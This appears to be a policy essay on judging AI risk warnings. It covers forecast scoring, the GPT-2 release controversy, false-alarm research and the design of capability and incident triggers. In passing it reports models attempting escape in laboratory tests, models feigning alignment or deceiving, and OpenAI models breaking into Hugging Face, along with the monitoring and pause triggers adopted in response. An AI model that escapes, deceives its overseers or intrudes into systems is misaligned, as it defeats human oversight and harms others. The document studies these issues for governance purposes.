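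Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a clear test beforehand either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also on the book's website, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Models may do nothing clearly alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares advise acting on the signs that already exist, such as models that tried to escape in laboratory tests. If they are right, waiting for stronger evidence could be fatal. But without that evidence, other people have to judge the warning mostly by its reasoning.

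The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed harm forecast is a reason to discount his confidence, but it is weak evidence about AI because it concerned a different technology. The reviewer accepts that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

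In July 2023, Dario Amodei gave a Senate subcommittee a capability warning that drew on an Anthropic study of biological weapons. He said that some steps in making such weapons require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks, and that the AI systems of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

Amodei then extrapolated the trend and saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years, AI systems "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put safeguards in place. He was forecasting a capability and did not predict when anyone would carry out an attack.

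Other parts of the testimony were less clear. He introduced the subject as "extraordinarily grave threats" over the next two to three years, and he wanted testers to prioritize national security risks because of their "imminence and severity". According to The Washington Times (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that several witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers within two years, and perhaps sooner. Blumenthal had turned a forecast of capability into a forecast of danger and dropped the three-year end of the range.

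The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and the evidence so far is mixed. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no large benefit for novices, which counts against the early end of the range. By then, however, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their models gave novices dangerous help, and the trial is weak evidence about models from the end of the period. Amodei gave no number for "substantial risk", so even a perfect trial in July 2026 could not have proved him wrong. The absence of a biological attack is almost no evidence for or against his forecast.

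The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which companies automate AI research during 2027 and soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In one ending, the superintelligence kills nearly everyone. *AI 2027* calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

When the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander also wrote that a hostile AI could move against humans "as early as 2030", so the harm would come at least three years after the date in the title.

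The most likely year for an event can differ a lot from the median of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2028, and there is a 65 percent chance that 2027 will end without the milestone.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past estimates by Kokotajlo and another author, Eli Lifland. The table adds the revision from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Each entry is a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

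| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo and July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Only the small move to later dates made headlines. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", though the estimate he had changed was for when AI would write code without help. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the year it had previously considered most likely with new medians or model outputs. It also objected to an Inc headline claiming that Kokotajlo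 had predicted "AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

Unlike most warnings about AI, *AI 2027* included predictions that anyone could soon check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. On a test of fixing real software problems, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85 percent, and the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75 percent, and by the same arithmetic the transition would run from August 2027 to December 2028.

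Other forecasters had also expected too much of AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. Their errors are therefore somewhat stronger evidence against early dates for human-level AI than the average error is.

The *AI 2027* team then found that it had erred in the other direction. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by then. They now think AI that can replace the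 best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028.

These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters want one. If developers do slow down, nobody will learn whether the forecasts were right, and some people will count them as further failures.

A forecast by Anthropic will fall due even sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that the forecast would be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but said it was hard to tell what probability Anthropic had in mind. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggested more than 50 percent. The author expected that AI might double the speed of research engineering inside AI companies by early 2027. METR's estimate for November 2026 already implies a larger effect, since doubling the overall rate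 of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of engineering.

### Forecasts of extinction

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

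Hubinger's estimate is a harm forecast that specifies an event, a period and a minimum probability. He kept it separate from his view of existing models, and considered current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

The forecast runs until September 2036, and even then it will be nearly impossible to score. Nobody will be left to score it if humanity dies out, and survival would be very weak evidence against him, because humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade even if the true chance of extinction were 10 percent.

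Other well-known estimates are even harder to assess because reports often leave out the period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and Amodei's of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", without a date for either. The outcomes also differ, since things could go very badly without everyone dying. If Hinton meant the next 30 years, his 20 percent would be about 0.7 percent a year at a constant hazard rate. That is a lower yearly risk than Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years, which works out to just over 1 percent a year.

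In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton himself describes anyone who gives such a number as "really just making a wild guess", which is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement. The number is still useful because it rules out some readings of what the person believes, so someone who says 10 percent can't later claim to have meant one in a million.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave the shortest deadline. When he joined, he gave no date, writing that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". By November, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, he saw a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Many people will remember November 2027 as the deadline, but "potential" could mean a chance of 2 percent or 60 percent.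 If no takeover happens by then, how much that counts against his warning depends on which he meant.

### GPT-2 and the best-known false alarm

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as using the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model.

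OpenAI's announcement combined a warning about the model's capabilities with a precaution. It did not predict a catastrophe or give a date for any harm. But people remembered phrases from the news headlines longer than the announcement itself. The Guardian's headline suggested that the model might be "too dangerous to release", and Wired's described it as "too dangerous to make public".

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, so withholding it could no longer keep the capability from anyone determined to get it. In November, OpenAI reported that readers in one survey found the model's text fairly credible, rating it 6.9 out of 10, but that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

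Critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate. The model soon looked weak beside its successors, and hobbyists can now train one like it for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI also set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement, which in hindsight made its caution look like publicity.

The claim that GPT-2 could write plausible text was correct, but the feared misuse of the model did not occur, as far as anyone could see in nine months. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how likely misuse seemed in February 2019 and how much was lost by delaying, and OpenAI published no estimate of that likelihood. The episode is not evidence that experts once expected GPT-2 to cause a disaster.

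### The "crying wolf" argument

People who cite GPT-2 often have a more general argument in mind:

1. People worried about AI predicted that earlier models would be dangerous.
2. Those models did little harm.
3. The predictions were therefore wrong.
4. People who are repeatedly wrong deserve less trust.
5. Today's warnings therefore deserve little attention.

Few of the well-known warnings included a dated prediction of disaster. The 2023 statement was about future systems, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement was a precaution. Proposing to test every model above a certain size doesn't imply that the next one will cause a disaster, just as inspecting a building for fire risk doesn't imply that it will burn. Some people did make dated predictions that failed, including Yudkowsky on nanotechnology, but their errors are not evidence about people who made none.

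Since the break-in at Hugging Face and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, it is also no longer true that AI models have done little harm. And a predicted harm can fail to happen because people acted on the warning. The Guardian's review lists Y2K among the catastrophes that never came, but programmers had spent years fixing the software.

If a prediction gave harm a low probability, the absence of harm doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe, then repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander, who has a stake in the question as a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks critics make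 the patient's mistake whenever a larger AI model turns out to be safe.

His example works because the dose keeps rising and every drug is toxic at some dose. A critic could deny that AI has a toxic dose, but even someone who takes that possibility seriously should not relax about the next model. Suppose a person sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never gain some dangerous capability, and a 5 percent chance for each of the next ten generations of models that the capability will first appear in that generation. If testers find nothing in the first five, the chance that it will ever appear falls from 50 to 33 percent. Yet the chance that the sixth generation has it rises from 5 percent to nearly 7, because fewer generations remain in which it could appear.

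Alexander thought it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems. OpenAI settled that question in September 2026, when it found that Astra could break into well-defended targets. Years of testing weaker models without finding this ability had not shown that the tests were pointless.

He does not excuse every repeated warning. He imagines a pundit who warns before each election that the winners will abolish democracy, though the danger has no reason to grow from one election to the next. People should lose trust in her quickly if she gives a 90 percent chance each time, and slowly if she gives 2 percent.

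A warning can be justified even when the disaster is unlikely. If missing a disaster would be 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a warning is worth giving whenever the chance of disaster is above about 2 percent. Even someone who judges the chance perfectly will see about 49 out of 50 warnings given at that level come to nothing. On this view, people should judge a source by whether about the right share of its warnings came true over many cases.

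The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose forecasters give probabilities for 50 possible disasters, and one happens. Someone who said 2 percent every time scores 0.0196, and a sceptic who said 0 percent every time scores 0.0200. An alarmist who said 30 percent every time scores 0.098, about five times as high.

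The Brier score thus penalizes exaggeration but barely separates a careful warner from someone who denies the danger entirely. A logarithmic score separates them better because it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A sceptic who called a disaster impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. Both methods need many warnings of the same kind, and repeated trials of human extinction are impossible.

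### Accountability and marketing

Both replies assume that the warner gave a low probability in advance, but many warners gave none. They can warn in words that suggest near-certainty, then explain after a year without the predicted harm that they only meant 2 percent. Critics are right to give no credit for a probability disclosed only afterward. An undated warning is even easier to defend, because its author can always answer that the time has not come.

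AI companies also have something to gain from warnings, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and because strict rules may be easier for large companies to bear than for new competitors. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using warnings to promote their products, with the aim of raising their valuations and inviting regulation that would favour them. Many people interpreted Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible value of $2 trillion.

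A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, but outsiders learn little from an announcement that a company would make whether or not its product was dangerous. Actions against one's own interest are better evidence of what people believe. OpenAI lost money and time when it paused training and delayed Astra. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, an admission few companies would choose as marketing to investors. These actions suggest that the people involved are sincere, but they could still be wrong about the risk.

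Axios' coverage shows how hard such warnings are to use. Axios called them "impossible to validate or appraise" but advised members of Congress to take notice. It also wrote that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat" in an article that opened with researchers warning that AI could destroy humans this decade.

### How people respond to false alarms

Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how false alarms affect public trust. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published the best-known evidence of harm in 2009. They compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different shares of false alarms. After controlling for other influences, such as tornado strength, they found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

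Those are large effects, but the study did not observe anyone deciding whether to shelter. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the model did not account for, such as how many people live in mobile homes, which offer little protection.

Surveys have since given mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action, although their impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not match the actual rates. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found in 2019 that, across four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people would protect themselves. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. These surveys rely on what people say they did or would do, which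 may differ from what they actually do.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, when officials had ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary in some places. They found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the next time. Residents seemed to accept that a storm can change course.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of false alarms. In a 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on many simulated winter nights. Salting cost a little, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting on nights that didn't freeze. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common. Their decisions were also worse when false alarms were very rare, because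 an aid that rarely gives false alarms tends to miss some freezes. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This makes sense because if salt costs a sixth of the penalty, it is worth using whenever the chance of a freeze is above about 17 percent. Someone who saw a 20 percent chance in the forecast understands why the road was salted on a night that stayed warm, which would otherwise look like a mistake.

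No published experiment appears to have tested whether failed AI predictions make people ignore later ones, or whether giving a probability prevents this. In the closest work, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They tested whether headlines about AI causing human extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms.

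The weather findings may transfer poorly to AI. Participants in the salt experiment learned the result after every decision, while someone who hears a ten-year AI forecast gets almost no feedback. Tornado warnings also come from one agency, but AI warnings come from many people who disagree, and the public may blame all of them when one person's prediction fails to come true on time. The false-alarm effect could therefore be stronger for AI than for tornadoes, or weaker because few people remember who predicted what.

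### Wording a warning so that each part can be scored

Someone issuing a warning can state the claim about capability separately from the predicted date and say what evidence would count against each. That can keep a missed date from discrediting a sound capability claim. The table applies this to a warning like Amodei's in July 2023, using invented probabilities.

| Part of the warning | Possible wording | How to score it |
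|---|---|---|
| Present capability | "Our model supplies some of the expert knowledge needed, but makes frequent errors." | Outside experts repeat the test within months |
| Capability forecast | "There is a 40 percent chance that by July 2026 a model without safeguards will at least triple novices' success at the core laboratory tasks." | A randomised trial of the best models available in July 2026 |
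| Harm forecast | "If such a model is widely available, we put the chance of an attack that kills more than 100 people at 1 percent a year." | Together with many other forecasts, and only if the condition comes true |
| Recommended action | "Governments should start building a testing programme now, because it will take two years." | Whether the programme really took that long, and what it found |

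The capability forecast is about a model without safeguards because companies were likely to add some. Amodei's forecast assumed that nobody would put safeguards in place, so it became hard to score once Anthropic had done so. Testers can still assess a model without safeguards by removing them for the trial, as they did in 2025.

The forecast probability of harm is too low to check by waiting to see whether an attack happens, so the forecaster should also predict earlier steps, such as how many people will try to misuse the model. If those predictions prove inaccurate, the forecast of harm deserves less trust, even though no attack was expected yet.

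Forecasters who change their minds should report the same quantity each time, such as the median, and explain why it changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland now do this about once a quarter. Frequent revisions give critics more to criticize, but they also make it harder to pretend that a date was certain.

Most people will hear only one sentence of a warning, so the date and what it refers to need to be in the same sentence. "By 2026, AI may be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen" is harder to turn into a prediction of mass death than "grave threats over the next two to three years".

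## Setting triggers and matching responses to them

Even a clear warning leaves open how to respond, so developers and governments can agree in advance on *triggers*, the conditions under which they will act. For dangerous AI, a trigger can be a measured capability, a forecast capability, or signs that someone has attempted or caused harm. These kinds of evidence justify different responses, and confusing them may lead someone to order an expensive emergency measure when a cheap permanent one would be enough.

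### What each trigger can justify

When testers find that a model has a dangerous capability, or can no longer rule it out, the developer needs measures it can keep up for as long as it has the model, because the model will be just as capable next year. Such measures include filtering answers, checking who the customers are and securing the weights. Security should come first, because a developer can add a filter after release but can't get stolen weights back.

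A capability forecast concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so there are no outputs to filter or weights to secure. The forecast is a good reason to start slow preparations that will still be useful if it is wrong by a year or two, such as hiring security staff or drafting a law on DNA screening.

Signs of harm include a break-in, a theft of weights or a sudden rise in blocked requests. Unlike a test of the model, they show that somebody is active now, so they can justify suspending accounts or disconnecting a network.

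| Trigger | Example | Suitable responses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | A model breaks into hardened test systems | Filters, limited access, secured weights | The developer, with outside testers checking |
| Forecast capability | Open models will probably match it within a year | Staff, research, new laws, replacement of old systems | Governments, and developers for their own safeguards |
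| Signs of attempted or actual harm | The same AI-run attack hits several hospitals in a week | Suspended accounts, disconnected systems, temporary restrictions | Staff on duty for one system, governments for a whole industry |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023 NIST listed imminent impacts, severe harm already occurring and the presence of catastrophic risk as separate grounds for calling a risk intolerable. The paper also explains that capability triggers are not enough, because company thresholds for hacking concentrate on new and spectacular attacks and can miss ordinary ones that AI makes easier. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. Investigators could learn of the campaign only from the attacks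 themselves.

OpenAI responded to both kinds of trigger in the summer of 2026. Right after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The August finding about Astra led to a narrower, continuing rule that OpenAI must monitor any use of that model with tools.

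OpenAI also has a trigger that works in minutes. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to show that harm is coming. This default makes sense because pausing one task costs little. If a pause costs $20,000 and could prevent a $10 million break-in, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above one in 500.

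### How early an alert has to come

An alert threshold has to leave enough time to put safeguards in place before a model reaches the critical level. Let K be the critical level, T the time between tests, B the time the safeguards take and d the time in which measured ability doubles. In the worst case, ability passes the alert threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out T months later and needs another B months to respond. Ability doubles (T + B)/d times in that period, so the alert threshold A must be no higher than

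A = K × 2^(−(T + B)/d)

If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to put safeguards in place, it needs nine months of notice. If ability doubles every four months, it will double 2.25 times in that period, so the alert must be set at about 21 percent of the critical level. If ability doubles every seven months, the alert can be set at about 41 percent.

| Time between tests | Time safeguards take | Alert level if ability doubles every 4 months | Alert level if it doubles every 7 months |
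|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 21% | 41% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 30% | 50% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 35% | 55% |
| 3 months | Already in place | 59% | 74% |
| 3 months | 24 months | 1% | 7% |

The bottom row could describe a new law. A model at 1 percent of a dangerous ability would barely register on a test, so its score couldn't serve as an alarm. Legislators get more time if the developer keeps the model private and open models take another seven months to match it, but the alert would still have to be set at 3 percent. Measures this slow therefore have to be triggered by a forecast.

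Overestimating the doubling time is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose the developer assumes ability doubles every seven months and sets the alert at 41 percent, but ability actually doubles every four. The model will then reach the critical level about five months after it passes the alert level. Testers may take three months to notice that it has passed the alert level, which leaves two months for six months of work. The developer then has to halt the model or go without adequate safeguards for four months. If the developer instead assumes four months and sets the alert at 21 percent, but ability doubles every seven, the safeguards are ready almost seven months early. Unless early safeguards are very expensive, the developer should use the shortest doubling time it considers plausible.

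A fixed buffer has a similar weakness. Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the company's later example, that buffer would last about ten months, or less than five if progress were twice as fast.

The formula works only with a measure of ability that can sensibly double, such as the length of the tasks a model completes. A test score of 60 percent can't double. In the Lyptus study of hacking, task length doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, a developer that considered tasks that take an expert 40 hours critical would need an alert at about 13 hours.

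Tests can also understate ability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) notes that a model may lack a capability in testing but show it when prompted differently, trained further or given more tools. If such changes could make the model 1.5 times as capable, the alert should drop from 21 percent to 14 percent.

Capability also rises in steps, because developers train one model and then a better one. A new model five times as capable as the last could go from just below the 21 percent alert to past the critical level with no test in between. Testing during training would catch some of these jumps.

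The people who chose K had to think about harm, but the developer can then set the alert using only its own schedule and a forecast of how fast ability will grow. The formula includes nothing about attackers, so two experts who agree on the doubling time should set the same alert even if one expects an attack in 2027 and the other expects none before 2040.

### Standing measures and emergency measures

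Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on the chance of harm, but some decisions require a much more precise estimate of that chance than others. Suppose a loss of 100 units is possible, and either of two measures would fully prevent it while in force. The first is a standing measure, such as better security, that costs 1 unit a year. The second is an emergency measure, such as shutting down a widely used service, that costs 10 units a month.

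The standing measure is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 1 percent a year. The emergency measure is worth taking only if the chance is above 10 percent a month, or 72 percent over a year. If the chance is a constant 5 percent a year, the standing measure prevents an average loss of 5 units a year and imposes a loss of 1. The same chance is about 0.43 percent a month, so the emergency measure would impose a loss of 10 units to prevent an average loss of less than half a unit.

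A decision-maker can therefore adopt the standing measure without knowing whether the true figure is 2 percent or 20 percent a year. Justifying the shutdown requires evidence that this month is unusually dangerous. By Bayes' rule, raising the chance from 0.43 percent to 10 percent takes evidence about 26 times as likely in a month when harm is coming as in an ordinary month. A test of the model can't provide that evidence, since the model is equally capable in both kinds of month, but the discovery that a thief is offering the weights for sale might.

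The calculation is different for a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. In a hypothetical case, delaying publication by a month for further testing means a loss of 10 units. If the model is dangerous, publishing it adds a 5 percent chance a year of losing 100 units. Over ten years, that is a 40 percent chance, or an expected loss of 40 units. If the tests would reveal the danger and stop the release, the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance that the model is dangerous is above 25 percent, and the chance of an attack in the coming month hardly matters.

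A capability trigger can justify a pause when it protects a choice the developer would otherwise lose, or covers a short gap until safeguards are ready. Koessler and colleagues include pausing among the fast responses that capability thresholds can trigger. They would use computing power only as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer scrutiny and some basic precautions.

### Replacing encryption without knowing when it will fail

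The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for a case in which the response takes years and the date of the danger is unknown. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the encryption and z the years until someone can break it. An organisation should start now if

x + y > z

Some data will still have the old encryption on the last day of the replacement, y years from now. A spy can copy that data and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken. The data has to stay secret for another x years, so it is safe only if the old encryption holds for x + y years.

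Nobody knows z, the number of years the encryption will hold, but a lower bound is enough to make the decision. Suppose cryptographers agree that it will hold for at least ten years but disagree about whether it will hold for 12 or 40. A hospital that has to keep its records secret for 25 years and needs five to replace its systems has a total of 30. That is more than ten, so it can't count on the old encryption and should start replacing its systems. A shop that needs one year of secrecy and two years of work has a total of three, so it can wait up to seven years whichever estimate is right.

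The lower bound proves only that the shop can safely wait. It doesn't prove that the hospital's records will leak, and if the encryption lasts 40 years, the hospital will have started replacing it earlier than necessary. The hospital accepts that risk because it must replace the encryption eventually and can't take back a copied file.

The rule also shows who should react to news like the encryption warnings of December 2026. If a discovery cuts the lower bound from ten years to four, the shop has one spare year instead of seven. The hospital should have started even when the bound was ten years. For digital signatures that matter only at the moment of use, x is zero, and an organisation can wait until the time left equals the time the replacement takes.

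In this rule, z is the date when someone gains the capability to break the encryption. The hospital doesn't have to forecast which spy will read its records or what harm will follow.

### Where estimates of harm come in

Deciding how capable is too capable still requires an estimate of harm. Koessler and colleagues propose three steps. A company or regulator first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Analysts then map the paths by which a model could lead to that harm. Finally, they work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

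In an example with invented numbers, a regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Intelligence agencies expect two serious attempts a year by people who would use the model, so the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. An attacker who has made the virus has a 2 percent chance of getting through all the other stages. The capability threshold is therefore a 2.5 percentage point increase in novices' success in the laboratory.

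If the agencies come to expect 20 attempts a year, the threshold drops to 0.25 points, even though no model has changed. Whoever sets a capability threshold should therefore record the number of attackers they assumed and revisit the threshold when that number changes.

The 2.5-point change in this example would also be hard to detect in practice. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was far too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a change, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group, more than 20 times as many as the trial had. A principled threshold may be impossible to measure, which is part of why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

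They see other benefits in setting the limit first. A company that has named an acceptable level of risk can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A risk limit can also use the same unit for hacking and biology, which helps a company avoid guarding heavily against one while neglecting an equal danger from the other. Many industries set an upper and a lower limit, as British nuclear regulators do. A company whose risk lies between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

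Jackson and colleagues object that capability thresholds treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous. They suggest using Bayesian networks instead. In these diagrams, each node represents something uncertain, such as the quality of a model's attack code, and arrows show which nodes influence others. Analysts give each node probabilities, and a program recalculates all of them when new evidence comes in.

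For example, a two-node network might link a model's capability to the chance of a major intrusion. Analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that the model can write expert-level attack code. They put the yearly chance of a major intrusion at 20 percent if it can and 5 percent if it can't, which gives 9.5 percent overall. The model then passes a test that 90 percent of expert-level models and 20 percent of other models pass. The chance that it is expert-level rises to 66 percent, and the chance of an intrusion rises to 15 percent. If the risk limit is 12 percent, the test result triggers a response. If defenders later halve the chance of an intrusion in both cases, the overall chance falls to about 7 percent and the response can end.

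An incident can also change the estimate of a model's capability. If a major intrusion happens before the test, the probability that the model is expert-level rises from 30 to 63 percent. One calculation can therefore use both test results and incidents, which most company frameworks handle separately.

The network's weakness is that it needs data that may be sparse. Jackson and colleagues would fill the gaps with expert opinion at first, treating each opinion as if it came from a certain number of past cases. If an expert estimates a 20 percent success rate and that opinion counts as ten cases, it is equivalent to two successes in ten attempts. If investigators then observe two successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is four in 50, or 8 percent. Phishing, the example Jackson and colleagues work through, is common enough that real data soon outweighs opinion. For engineered epidemics,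 the estimate will stay close to the experts' guesses. A network is therefore most useful for frequent cyberattacks, and for rare catastrophes a plain capability threshold is probably harder to manipulate.

### Agreeing on a response before agreeing on a date

People who disagree about when a capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky presents this as the main advantage of if-then commitments. Someone who expects the capability soon will expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away, or will never come, will expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

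His example commitment applies if a model's advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once the commitment applies, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't do both should not keep the model at all.

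Because evaluations usually test easier tasks than the real one, Karnofsky would let the response begin when a model nears the capability threshold. He also wants developers to forecast when they will reach the threshold and plan their hiring around that date. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later outlined six capabilities that might deserve such preparation.

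*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that in 2020 people would have promised to pause development if an AI showed what looked like deception or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. The post considers this a failure and concludes that companies should honour the promise they would have made.

The imagined promise has no test for triggering the pause, so a single odd laboratory result might count, and no safeguard that would end it. Karnofsky's version has both. It is fair to complain that people shift thresholds they never wrote down, but the post is better read as an argument for writing the next commitment precisely than as proof that somebody broke the last one.

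Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments work poorly against some dangers. They work best against a few large, preventable catastrophes. When harm builds up through many smaller incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch for incidents and respond to them. The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026 were harm of this kind, and a trigger based on incidents would have suited them better than one based on what the newest model could do.

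### Who should decide

Testing a model and deciding how much risk the public should bear are different jobs. Developers know their models best, but they also profit from releasing them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators to have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk. The industry largely accepts this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) concludes that the acceptable balance of risk and benefit is a matter for public debate and suitable institutions.

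In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *An Alien Mind*. He argued for turning company frameworks into widely mandated safety bars that developers must meet to continue, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer to justify continuing.

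Outsiders also need a way to check whether a model has reached a trigger. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessment protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is more access than outside testers have usually had, but it is voluntary, and assessors at one company can't tell whether a rival's model has reached the same trigger.

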